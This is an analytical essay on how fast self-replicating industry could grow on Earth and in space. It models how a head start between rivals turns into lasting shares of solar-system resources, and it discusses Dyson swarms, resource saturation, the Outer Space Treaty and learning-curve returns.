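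In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that present-day solar power takes about 1.6 years to produce the energy used to build it, which limits growth to 0.64 per year. Binder also considers a system designed for fast copying, with very thin panels that last one year instead of 25. This system would take about ten days to produce the energy used to build it, even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. After adding the energy needed to build the factories, and delays along the supply chain, Binder finds that the shortest possible doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

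This limit applies only to the power system and assumes abundant robot labour and layered perovskite solar cells, which nobody yet makes at scale. Other industries would probably be slower. If energy were free, the maximum rate of 1.15 per year would rise only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be even harder to speed up.

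Delays become more important as growth gets faster. Suppose an industry produces new machines at a rate of r per year for each machine it has, but every new machine has to wait L years before it starts work. The growth rate then satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

With r = 0.8 and no delay, the industry doubles in about 10 months. A two-year delay raises this to 22 months. Making the machines twice as productive would halve the doubling time without a delay, but with the two-year delay it would only reduce it to about 15 months. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury is an extreme case, with a five-year processing delay.

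Some delays have physical causes. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time before most of its chips work. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, which is about as fast as large projects are completed today. An engineer commenting on the third part of Binder's series estimated that machines a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes speed up at smaller scales. Ovens and electric motors are among the exceptions.

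Living things already copy themselves much faster than any factory can. The fastest microalgae double every couple of hours, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use the flies and rats to argue that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. These animals show that physics allows complex things to be copied quickly. But rats eat ready-made proteins and vitamins, so their closure is far lower than that of a factory that starts with rock. Microalgae need only sunlight, air, water and minerals, but as Binder points out, they cannot generate electricity or hold up a large structure.

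Waste heat limits the size of industry on Earth more than its speed of doubling. Nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) analyses how this heat would affect Earth-like planets if energy use kept growing exponentially. After about six doublings from today's level, human energy use would equal 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If that energy came from nuclear power, for example, its heating effect would be roughly two-thirds that of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

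Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but the land available for them is limited. By Binder's figures, covering all the land on Earth with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little more than eight doublings above present use. An economy that doubled every year would therefore reach one of these limits within a decade, and further growth would have to happen in space.

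### What changes away from Earth

Steady sunlight would shorten the doubling time. A collector in open space at Earth's distance from the Sun continuously receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, whereas sunny places on Earth average perhaps 200 to 250 over day and night. The collector also needs no batteries. In Binder's model, removing the batteries raises the growth rate of a solar-powered economy from 0.45 to 0.68 per year, which cuts the doubling time from 18 months to 12. Most of the Moon would lack this advantage because of its long nights.

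The absence of a biosphere would do little to speed up the first doublings, beyond removing the need for pollution controls. It would mainly allow industry to double many more times, because Mercury or an asteroid does not have to stay cool enough to live on.

Scarce carbon and water would lengthen the doubling time, especially on the Moon, where the soil is only about 0.01% carbon. Binder's short-lived solar power system contains nearly 4 kilograms of carbon per kilowatt, so a factory would have to process at least 37 tonnes of lunar soil for each kilowatt. Designers would probably reduce this amount by using glass and metal instead of plastic, and panels in a vacuum need no protection from rain. Some asteroids are rich in both carbon and water, but most are much farther away than the Moon.

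Cargo can reach the Moon in a few days, but a fuel-efficient trip from Earth to the main asteroid belt takes more than a year. If every new machine had to wait two years for something from Earth, the doubling time would more than double, as in the example above. An industry that made everything it needed on one body would avoid most of this delay, so long transfers mainly slow industries that have low closure.

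Machines are harder to cool in a vacuum because they have no air or water to carry heat away and must radiate it. Radiating a megawatt of waste heat at room temperature takes about 1,100 square metres of panels that radiate from both sides. At 900 kelvin the same panels could radiate 81 times as much, so smelters would be fairly easy to cool. Chips, motors and batteries, which must stay cooler, would need large radiators that add to the mass the industry has to copy. Heat also offsets part of the gain from moving closer to the Sun. A flat black panel facing the Sun reaches about 60°C at Earth's distance and about 260°C at Mercury's, which is too hot for ordinary solar cells.

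Radiation and difficult repairs would make equipment fail sooner, and the added failure rate would subtract directly from the growth rate. If an extra tenth of all machines failed every year, a growth rate of 0.59 per year would fall to 0.49, and the doubling time would rise from 14 months to 17. Slow radiation damage to solar cells would matter less, because most equipment in a fast-growing industry is new. At a growth rate of 0.59, its average age is only about 20 months.

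The small size of the seed could be a bigger handicap than any of these. Binder's tables describe full-sized plants that can buy from hundreds of other industries. A 100-tonne seed cannot contain all those industries, so it has to import many products or do without them, as Ellery's replicator does without chips. Unless Earth kept supplying the parts that are hardest to make, a young space industry would therefore probably take longer to double than the 18 months to two years that Binder's figures suggest for electrified industry on Earth. Once it was large enough to have every kind of plant, a space industry in constant sunlight could double faster than an industry on Earth with the same technology.

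## What a head start is worth when rivals grow at the same rate

At the doubling times in published designs for space factories, a one-year head start could put the leader anywhere from half a doubling to more than three doublings ahead. If both rivals grow steadily at the same rate, the leader stays that many doublings ahead, so the ratio of their sizes stays constant for as long as the growth lasts.

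### A fixed ratio and a widening gap

Suppose two rivals start with identical seeds of mass M₀, and each industry doubles every T years. The leader starts at time zero and the latecomer starts D years later. At any later time t, the two industries have these masses:

leader = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

latecomer = M₀ × 2^((t − D)/T)

Dividing the leader's mass by the latecomer's cancels both M₀ and t:

ratio = 2^(D/T)

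For example, if two rivals each start with a 100-tonne seed that doubles in mass every year, and one starts a year earlier, the leader has 200 tonnes when the latecomer's 100 tonnes start work. Ten years later the leader has 204,800 tonnes and the latecomer has 102,400. The gap has grown from 100 tonnes to more than 100,000, but the leader's share of the installed industry is still two-thirds.

The latecomer also stays one year behind, reaching each size a year after the leader did. The funder Coefficient Giving compares economies that adopt AI at different times to cyclists in a race. If two riders stay 30 seconds apart as the road turns from flat to downhill, the distance between them grows. In the same way, the difference in tonnes between two growing industries increases even if the delay between them stays fixed.

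The leader's share of the total is 2^(D/T) / (1 + 2^(D/T)). The table shows the effect of a one-year head start at different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Doublings in one year | Leader's size (latecomer = 1) | Leader's share of installed industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.03 | 1.02 | 50.6% |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 1.15 | 53% |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.41 | 59% |
| 1 year | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 80% |
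| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 94% |
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096 | 99.98% |

The first row is close to current growth rates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. At that pace, starting a year late lowers output by only about 2%. In the last row, the same delay leaves the latecomer with almost nothing. The lead therefore has to be measured in doublings. A 90% share requires a lead of 3.2 doublings and a 99% share requires 6.6, whether a doubling takes a month or a decade.

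Equal growth also preserves the effects of accidents. If a leader has twice as many factories as its rival and loses half of them, the two become level and stay level until something else happens to one of them.

### Making up for lost time with a larger seed

A latecomer that starts D years after the leader can catch up immediately if its seed is 2^(D/T) times as large as the leader's original seed, where T is the doubling time in years. Each doubling of the seed makes up for one doubling time of delay. If the leader started with 100 tonnes five years ago and doubles every year, the latecomer needs 3,200 tonnes. That is more than SpaceX's Falcon rockets lift to orbit in a year, and only a fraction of what they lift could travel on to the Moon. If the leader doubles every six months, the latecomer needs 102,400 tonnes.

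Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, estimates the cost of catching up in a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future*. In Stone's example, someone starts a Dyson swarm by launching a first set of solar collectors, and the swarm's collector area grows about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. If the first set cost $500 million, a rival who starts four years later has to spend $40 billion to match the swarm. Stone adds that building and launching that many collectors might take so long that the rival could never catch up.

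An 80-fold increase in four years is 6.3 doublings, or one every 7.6 months. A 150-fold increase in five years is 7.2 doublings, or one every 8.3 months. The doubling time averages about eight months, but growth isn't perfectly steady. The collectors less than double between the fourth year and the fifth, which implies a doubling time of about 13 months for that period. Stone has not published the model behind these numbers.

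Forty billion dollars is less than two years of NASA's budget, so a large country could afford to catch up after four years if it could build and launch the equipment quickly. But the price of catching up also doubles every eight months, so after ten years it would be about $16 trillion, roughly half of what the United States produces in a year.

When rivals grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of the leader's size to the latecomer's stays constant from the day the latecomer starts. Stone instead attributes the first mover's advantage to a feedback loop that "kicks in at the end", because most of a Dyson swarm appears in the last few years of construction. That late surge makes the gap easy to see on a graph but doesn't change the ratio.

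In a reply to a comment, Stone describes the five-year construction time in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury as "essentially the doubling time". With a five-year doubling time, a one-year lead would give a share of only 53%. But the plan's figures imply a doubling time of six to seven months, and the same lead would then give a share of 77% to 80%.

A country can also combine a larger seed with a head start. Forethought asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If every country started at the same time, with a seed in proportion to its output, the leading country would keep 60% of the industry. A head start of one doubling would raise its share to 75%, and one of 2.6 doublings to 90%. These are shares of installed industry, which become shares of resources only if each country can claim matter and sunlight in proportion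 to what it has built.

### Small differences in growth rate

The ratio stays fixed only while the two growth rates are exactly equal. If the leader grows at rate g₁ and the latecomer at rate g₂, then s years after the latecomer starts,

ln(ratio) = g₁D + (g₁ − g₂)s

The first term, the head start, stays constant while the second grows every year. Even a small difference in growth rates therefore eventually outweighs any head start, provided the difference lasts and growth does not reach a limit.

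A leader that doubles every 12 months and starts two years early is four times as large as a latecomer when the latecomer starts. If the latecomer doubles every 11 months, it gains one-eleventh of a doubling each year and catches up after 22 years. After another 22 years, it is four times as large as the former leader. If the leader doubles every 11 months and the latecomer every 12, the leader is about 4.5 times as large when the latecomer starts, and that ratio doubles every 11 years.

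A faster latecomer can catch up only if enough doublings remain. If it grows 10% faster, it needs ten of the leader's doublings to make up each doubling of the leader's head start. A 100-tonne seed would take about 54 doublings to reach the mass of the asteroid belt, so the latecomer could overcome a head start of nearly five doublings in that time. That is almost five years if the leader doubles every year, or almost five months if it doubles every month.

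A difference of 10% is well within the uncertainty of every estimate of doubling time. A better site, a faster design or a decision to reinvest more of the output could easily produce one. Two rivals on different bodies with different machines would be unlikely to grow at the same rate for decades, so the equal-rates result is best used as a baseline.

### Whether rivals would let a long gap open

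In the comments on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, challenged Stone's account of the race. He agreed that a one-year gap in starting would be decisive, but argued that for this reason no such gap would arise between groups with the necessary technology. He compared waiting a year to the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

That comparison fits some doubling times better than others. At the recent pace of one doubling every 30 years, a century of growth is 3.3 doublings. An industry would fit that into a year if it doubled about every three and a half months. If it doubled once a year, waiting a year would be more like giving up 30 years of ordinary growth, and the latecomer would still have a third of the total. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo gives the example of a million-tonne colony that doubles every month and could take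 Mercury apart in about four years. At that rate, a one-year gap would be decisive because the leader would be about 4,000 times as large.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, discusses similar pressure on countries not to wait. The interview's summary warns that a country that delays could face rivals ten, then 100, then 1,000 times its size. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months.

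Kokotajlo's argument covers only groups that already have the technology. A rival that wants to start but doesn't know how can fall years behind. SpaceX, for example, first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015. Blue Origin worked on reusable rockets throughout the next decade but did not land an orbital booster until November 2025. The Bennett School's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) argues that reusability and experience give the leading launch company self-reinforcing advantages. That company would also be well placed to deliver the first seed.

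Economists disagree about whether rivals usually close such gaps. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines early leads in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. It sets out the view that leads tend to erode because rivals can also invest and imitate. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leads to last once AI systems do the research, because there would be no human employees who knew the important secrets and could leak them. The reader thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

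A gap could also open if rivals are slow to notice or are busy with something else. Stone thinks a nation might get away with starting early if it already had mines and factories in space, if other nations were fighting for survival, or if it invested far more than anyone else would consider. It might also build slowly and in secret. The builders could pose as an asteroid mining company and keep their thin collectors edge-on to Earth so telescopes would hardly see them. Stone puts the chance of hiding the project at only about 20% and doesn't expect it to stay hidden for long. At Stone's implied pace, two years of secrecy would allow three doublings, enough for an eightfold lead.

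Another commenter, David T, doubted that the lead would be secret or permanent. Most of the necessary technology does not exist, and David T compared the researchers working on it now to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory. Developing the technology quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. This is a strong objection to a secret start in the next few years, but a weaker one later, if several companies already run large mines in space and one of them quietly begins to keep its output to expand its own operations.

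Rivals who react immediately still have to build and launch a seed before they can start growing. If that takes three months and both sides' industry doubles every year, the leader ends up with 54% of the total. If it doubles every month, the leader ends up with 89%. Kokotajlo's argument is a reason to think long gaps between capable rivals are less likely, but with very fast replication a short gap would be enough to give the leader a dominant share.

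### Counting industry on Earth

Kokotajlo also objected that Stone should have compared everything the rivals own, since anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth as well. By Binder's and Forethought's estimates, industry on Earth could grow about as fast as many of the space designs, and it would start from a vastly larger base than any seed.

Forethought estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. In one of its examples, a company starts with $1 trillion of capital, doubles it every month, and passes the rest of the world after nine months. The company catches up only because everyone else's capital doesn't grow in the example. If theirs also doubled every month, the company's capital would stay at about 1/400 of theirs.

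The same arithmetic applies to a small industry in space. Suppose one party starts a space industry with a $500 million seed, while a rival stays on Earth with $100 trillion of capital, and both double every year. After eight years the space industry is worth $128 billion and the rival's capital is worth about $26,000 trillion. The rival could match the space industry by sending 1/200,000 of its capital to space. Even if equipment cost 100 times as much in space, it would need to send only 0.05%.

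A latecomer might gain by waiting if a young industry on the Moon doubles more slowly than industry on Earth. With doubling times of two years on the Moon and 18 months on Earth, the leader's seed grows eightfold in six years while the latecomer's capital on Earth grows sixteenfold. If the latecomer then spends the same fraction of its capital as the leader did, it can send a seed twice the size of the leader's whole lunar industry, provided the cost per tonne sent has not risen. The leader could respond by sending more equipment if it also has a growing industry on Earth.

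Waiting stops being cheap once growth on Earth slows, which might happen after about eight doublings because there is no more land for solar panels. If the rival in the $100 trillion example stopped growing after eight years, it would still be able to catch up for a long time, but the price of doing so would double every year. About 26 years after the leader started, its space industry would be worth as much as everything the rival owned.

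Tom Davidson of Forethought, also commenting on Stone's post, suggested that industry on Earth has so much room to grow that one party might dominate before anyone goes to space. This would require growth to keep accelerating, because steady growth at equal rates would leave the parties' shares on Earth unchanged. Stone replied that an early start in space might be an advantage in the long run because growth on Earth will eventually slow or reach a limit.

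## How a temporary lead becomes a lasting share when resources run out

Space has far more room for industry than Earth does, but the solar system's matter and sunlight are finite. When two growing industries start to use up the same resources, both have to slow down. The latecomer then loses its chance to catch up by growing faster, so the leader may keep whatever lead it has by then.

### Two industries and one pool

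Suppose two industries of mass A and B draw on one pool of material that can support a total mass of K. Both grow at rate g while the pool is almost untouched, and slow down as it fills:

dA/dt = gA × (1 − (A + B)/K)

dB/dt = gB × (1 − (A + B)/K)

The term in brackets is the fraction of the pool that is still free. When half the pool is free, both industries grow at half their original rate, and when none is free, both stop growing. Their proportional growth rates are always equal, so the ratio of A to B never changes.

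For example, if two industries double in size every year and one starts a year earlier, the leader is twice the size of its rival. If they keep growing this way until they have used up the asteroid belt decades later, the leader ends up with two-thirds of the material (1.6 × 10²¹ kg) and the latecomer with one-third (0.8 × 10²¹ kg).

Unequal growth rates can still change the ratio, but only while there is something left to take. If the industries grow at rates g₁ and g₂, then

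d ln(A/B)/dt = (g₁ − g₂) × (1 − (A + B)/K)

The right-hand side falls to zero as the pool fills, so a faster design that arrives after saturation can't gain share by growing. From then on, shares of matter change only if the owners trade them, a government taxes them or somebody takes them by force. Shares of output can change more easily. A latecomer with a third of all solar collectors would produce half the power if its collectors were twice as efficient as the leader's.

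The model assumes that both parties can reach every part of the pool with equal ease and that owners replace worn-out machines without losing their place. Neither assumption holds for every resource in space.

### How long a latecomer has

A 100-tonne seed needs about 54 doublings to match the mass of the asteroid belt. The table converts this into years and shows how late a rival with the same seed and growth rate could start and still get a tenth or a hundredth of the belt.

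| Doubling time | Time to fill the belt | Latest start for a tenth | Latest start for a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.5 years | 3 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 54 years | 3.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 5 years | 270 years | 16 years | 33 years |

A rival can start too late to win a large share even when almost all of the belt is still unused. With annual doubling, the leader has used less than one part in 150 million of the belt after 27 years, but a rival that started then would finish with less than a hundred-millionth of it. To do better, the rival would need a much larger seed or a faster design.

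Bigger pools add surprisingly little time. One a thousand times as massive as the belt would take only ten more doublings to fill.

The same is true of energy. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give the time to reach a limit as k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present energy use. They calculate that k is 9.1 for all the sunlight that reaches Earth and 30.6 for the Sun's total output. At 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, energy use would reach the Sun's output in about 200 years. An industry that doubled every year would get there in 44 years, 31 of them after passing the total sunlight that reaches Earth.

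*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy people capture today, which is fewer than 12 doublings. Most of the growth that rivals could compete over would therefore happen in space.

### Why the end comes suddenly

The last three doublings take an industry from using an eighth of a resource to using all of it. Elvis and Milligan (2019) argue in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* that people are bad at noticing exponential growth until this late stage, and propose limiting development to an eighth of the solar system. An industry that doubled every month would go from that limit to using the other seven-eighths in three months.

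In the shared-pool model, such a limit lowers K and makes saturation arrive three doublings sooner, but it doesn't change the ratio between the parties. It would help latecomers only if governments later divided the reserve by some rule other than the size of each party's industry.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury ends in the same sudden way. They say only that "most" of the mass loss comes in the last four of the plan's 31 years, but their assumptions imply about 98%. Each square kilometre of collectors powers the launch of enough material each year to build roughly 130 more. With the five-year processing delay, steady growth would double the collector area about every eight and a half months. The last four years contain 5.6 such doublings, so only about 2% of the material would leave before they begin. At the plan's average pace of six to seven months per doubling, the last four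 years would account for just over 99%.

A swarm that collected a thousandth of the Sun's output would be ten doublings short of collecting all of it. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, it would already collect about 19 billion times the energy humanity uses, or 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Its owner could be vastly more powerful than everyone on Earth while 99.9% of the Sun's light was still uncollected.

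Waste heat could make resources run out more gradually. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's entire output were turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin. Keeping the launch equipment solid would prolong the disassembly by decades to millennia, depending on how much heat the equipment could withstand. During that time, material would leave Mercury at a roughly steady rate, and each party's share would depend on how much of the surface it controlled. Asteroids would shed heat more easily because they are spread out.

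### When travel sets the pace

An industry that has filled the sites around it can grow only as fast as it reaches new ones. If it spreads at constant speed through evenly scattered resources, its holdings grow with the cube of time. Across a flat region they grow with the square, and if it opens the same number of sites every year, they grow in a straight line. With a head start of D years, the leader's size relative to the latecomer's is then

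ratio = (t / (t − D))ⁿ

where t is the time since the leader started and n is 3, 2 or 1. The table gives the ratio for a one-year head start.

| Years since the leader started | Doubling every year | Cube of time | Square of time | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

Exponential growth preserves the leader's proportional advantage, but when travel limits growth, that advantage almost disappears within a few decades.

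Beyond the solar system, growth cannot stay exponential indefinitely, because nothing can expand faster than light. Nachtrieb and Smith consider a civilisation that collects the energy of every star within a radius X. To keep growing at rate r, it has to push its boundary outwards at rX/3, which reaches the speed of light, c, when X is 3c/r. An industry that doubled every year would hit this limit at a radius of 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

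*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes an earlier version of this argument, which McInnes called the "light cage limit" in 2002. McInnes expected a civilisation that reached the limit to either collapse or choose to restrain its growth. But it could also keep expanding as fast as its ships can travel, and then leads would shrink.

A latecomer can gain a share only if it has somewhere of its own to expand into. If both parties start from the same place and the leader occupies everything it passes, the latecomer can never catch up with the frontier and gets nothing. If they start from different places, the latecomer has to begin before the leader's ships arrive, so the head start must be shorter than the travel time between the two places.

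Travel is a weaker limit inside the solar system, because a large industry can expand to many asteroids at once. For settling other galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg recommend a similar approach, sending probes straight to every target instead of from one galaxy to the next. A leader with a million tonnes of industry could build seeds for thousands of asteroids and launch them together. It would face the travel delay only once, and then each seed would start doubling at its new site. A latecomer could do the same a few years later, but the ratio between the two industries would stay close to its original value until the asteroids ran out.

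### Which resources fill first

The best sites are likely to fill while most of the solar system is still empty. On the Moon, whoever first occupied the few sunlit ridges near the poles would grow faster as well as gain the land. Asteroids that pass close to Earth are also convenient, but their total mass is only a tiny fraction of the main belt's. The main belt, the moons of the outer planets and the comets would stay open longest.

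Whether matter or sunlight runs out first depends on the thickness of the collectors. At the 4 kilograms per square metre in the Mercury plan, the whole asteroid belt would make enough collectors to cover about 1.4% of a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit. At 57 grams per square metre, it would make enough to cover the entire sphere.

Sunlight is unusual because a party can lose it without losing any equipment, if another party's collectors closer to the Sun shade its own. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that a swarm in random orbits captures a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the light, where τ is the total area of its collectors divided by the area of a sphere at the swarm's distance from the Sun. A swarm with τ = 1 captures 63% of the light rather than all of it, because some of its collectors shade others.

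Suppose the leader has such a swarm and a latecomer builds another with τ = 1 inside it. The latecomer captures 63% of the sunlight, and the leader captures 63% of the remaining 37%, or about 23% of the total. If the latecomer's swarm is half as far from the Sun, it needs a quarter of the leader's collector area. A much smaller party could therefore take most of the light from an established one, which cannot happen in the shared-pool model.

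The leader could respond by moving closer to the Sun too, until the heat became too much for its machines. It might already be that close, since Wright finds that a small swarm does best as close to its star as its machines can survive. The closest workable orbits would then be the scarce resource, and no one could shade a leader that filled them.

A party whose sunlight was blocked by another's swarm would still receive that swarm's waste heat. In Wright's idealised calculation, a shell at 300 kelvin could turn up to 95% of direct sunlight into useful work. Behind a complete inner shell at 1,000 kelvin, it could use up to 70% of the energy that came through. Real machines would do worse, and the outer party would get nothing if the inner party beamed its energy elsewhere.

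Wright also finds that extra collectors add very little per gram once a swarm uses about a tenth of a star's light. A leader that mainly wanted to collect energy efficiently might stop there and leave room for others, but one that wanted to dominate would have reason to continue.

Collisions could limit the number of collectors before shading does. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, points out that collisions become harder to avoid as collectors get larger or more numerous. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests reducing the danger by stacking the orbits in parallel planes so that they don't cross. Sunlight would have to push on the reflectors to hold them in these unusual orbits. Rivals sharing a region would also have to agree on who used which plane.

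### Taking new resources in proportion to output

In Forethought's "Grabbing New Resources Argument", Davidson applies the idea of saturation to whole economies, arguing that a country that controlled most of the Sun's energy would dominate economically even if it never took anything from another country.

If every country takes space resources in proportion to its output, the leading country becomes no more dominant, but its temporary advantage could become permanent. Davidson imagines that the United States reaches 90% of world output because of its lead in technology. Eventually it runs out of things to invent, and other countries catch up by copying its technology. If it has taken 90% of the solar system by then, they will still have far fewer resources.

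The argument requires the leader to turn its output into holdings in space before the others catch up. Filling the asteroid belt would take 54 years at one doubling a year, so if the leader's technological lead lasted only ten years, the belt would still be almost empty when it ended. The latecomers could then grow as fast as the leader, but that would not automatically erase the existing difference in size.

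Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything. The shared-pool model gives no reason to expect this if everyone starts at the same time and grows at the same rate. A longer head start would change the result, and it might also change if claiming resources were much easier than using them.

Suppose a one-tonne machine on an asteroid were enough to claim it. The main belt has more than a million asteroids at least a kilometre across, so claiming a million of them would take a million tonnes of machines. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year could grow to that mass in a little over 13 years, about 40 years before it could use the whole belt. A rival that started 14 years late might find nothing left to claim, but one that started a year late and spent the same fraction of its output on claims would get about a third of the asteroids. Allowing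 such small machines to secure whole asteroids would therefore give latecomers much less time, but would not by itself turn a small lead into total control.

The results would be more lopsided if the first party to reach a body got all of it. The dwarf planet Ceres contains nearly 40% of the belt's mass, and the four largest bodies together contain about 60%. A party that reached all four a week before its rival would then have most of the belt's mass, even if their industries were the same size.

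Davidson expects other countries to resist if they foresee that the leader will become strong enough to dominate them, though the leader might win them over by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. The outcome would depend heavily on whether a claim gave its holder any right to keep others out.

### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, bars countries from appropriating the Moon or an asteroid by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. It also gives all countries free access to every area of a celestial body. Landing a small machine on each of a million asteroids would therefore not give the machines' owner legal title to any of the asteroids.

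A country keeps jurisdiction over the objects it launches, including machines, and being in space or on another body does not change who owns them. Countries must also consult each other before activities that could cause harmful interference. A rival has no right to push aside a party's equipment on a polar ridge, even though that party does not own the ridge.

The treaty is unclear on whether a company owns the material it digs up. A 2015 US law gives American companies rights to the resources they extract, and the Artemis Accords, US-led principles for space exploration, also treat extraction as lawful. Some lawyers argue that the treaty forbids it. The treaty also sets no limit on how much one party may extract or how long its factory may stay on a site, and it has no rule on whether one party may shade another's collectors.

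These gaps matter more for self-replicating industry than for ordinary mining. If extraction is lawful, a company that is not allowed to own an asteroid could still turn it piece by piece into machines that it does own, until nothing was left for anyone else to use. A country could also withdraw from the treaty on one year's notice, and an industry that doubles annually would double once in that time.

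## Increasing returns and faster-than-exponential growth

Saturation fixes the ratio between rivals' sizes, so a leader benefits from anything that raises its ratio before then. That ratio stays constant if identical industries grow exponentially, but it rises in the leader's favor if an industry's growth rate increases with its size, even when both sides use the same machines.

An industry can grow faster than exponentially if it has increasing returns, meaning that doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output. Its growth rate then rises as it gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

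### One equation with three outcomes

A single equation describes slower-than-exponential, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth:

dx/dt = k x^p

Here x is the size of the industry, k measures how productive its machines are, and the exponent p sets how growth depends on size. The equation comes from research on self-copying molecules, and von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, apply it to wealth. For any p other than 1, its solution is

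x(t) = [x₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

where x₀ is the starting size.

When p is less than 1, large industries grow proportionally more slowly than small ones, and the size ratio of two rivals with equal k tends to 1. If p is 1/2 and the rivals start with 60% and 40% of the total, the leader has 51% by the time it has grown 100-fold. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2017) shows that if new units can form only at the edge of a cluster, p is 1/2 on a flat surface and 2/3 in three dimensions. An industry whose spread depends on travel grows the same way.

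When p is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays fixed. When p is more than 1, the ratio keeps rising and the larger party ends up with nearly everything. The table shows this for p = 2 and k = 0.01, with rivals that start at 60 and 40.

| Years | Leader | Latecomer | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 1 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
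| 1.6 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Under the equation, the leader's size becomes infinite after one year and eight months, when the latecomer's is only 120. No real industry could become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then. Until it does, the latecomer follows the same curve as the leader, ten months behind. With exponential growth, a ten-month delay would always leave the latecomer the same number of doublings behind, but here that number grows because the leader doubles faster and faster.

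Better machines also help a latecomer less than they do under exponential growth, where any lasting advantage in k eventually overcomes a head start. With p = 2, von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry find that the competitor with the larger product of k and starting size wins, so a latecomer with 40 units against a leader's 60 needs machines more than 50% better. The requirement is much lower if p is only slightly above 1. With p = 1.1, machines a little over 4% better would be enough.

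However, even a small departure of p from 1 has a large effect if the rivals differ enormously in size. At 5% interest with ordinary compounding (p = 1), €1 and €1 billion both take 100 years to grow 148-fold. If p were 1.05, by von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry's formula, the €1 would take 88 years and the €1 billion would take 31.

### Learning by doing

The best-measured source of increasing returns is experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of making aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. This is Wright's law, and the percentage is the learning rate. Our World in Data gives a learning rate of 20% for solar panels and charts falling prices for 66 technologies.

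In memory chip production, for example, the savings come from making fewer defective chips as the factory gains experience. Up to 90% of the output can be defective early in a new chip's life, but this can fall below 10%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average learning rate of 20% across seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 22% from more recent data.

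Costs usually fall as producers gain experience, but some of that fall has other causes. In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found a learning rate of only 9.2% for electric-car batteries after removing the effects of larger factories, cheaper inputs and general technical progress. At that rate, production has to double about seven times to halve the cost, compared with about three times at 20%.

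These learning rates imply values of p if the work needed to copy a factory falls by the same percentage as cost. At a 20% learning rate, the industry's growth rate then rises by a quarter every time its cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output is roughly proportional to size in a fast-growing industry, so p is about 1.32. A learning rate of 9.2% gives about 1.14.

These values are probably too high for a young industry on the Moon. If engineers on Earth have already built a million tonnes of similar machines, the first few hundred tonnes built on the Moon add almost nothing to their experience. Only the new parts of the work, such as refining lunar soil in a vacuum, would start near the beginning of the learning curve.

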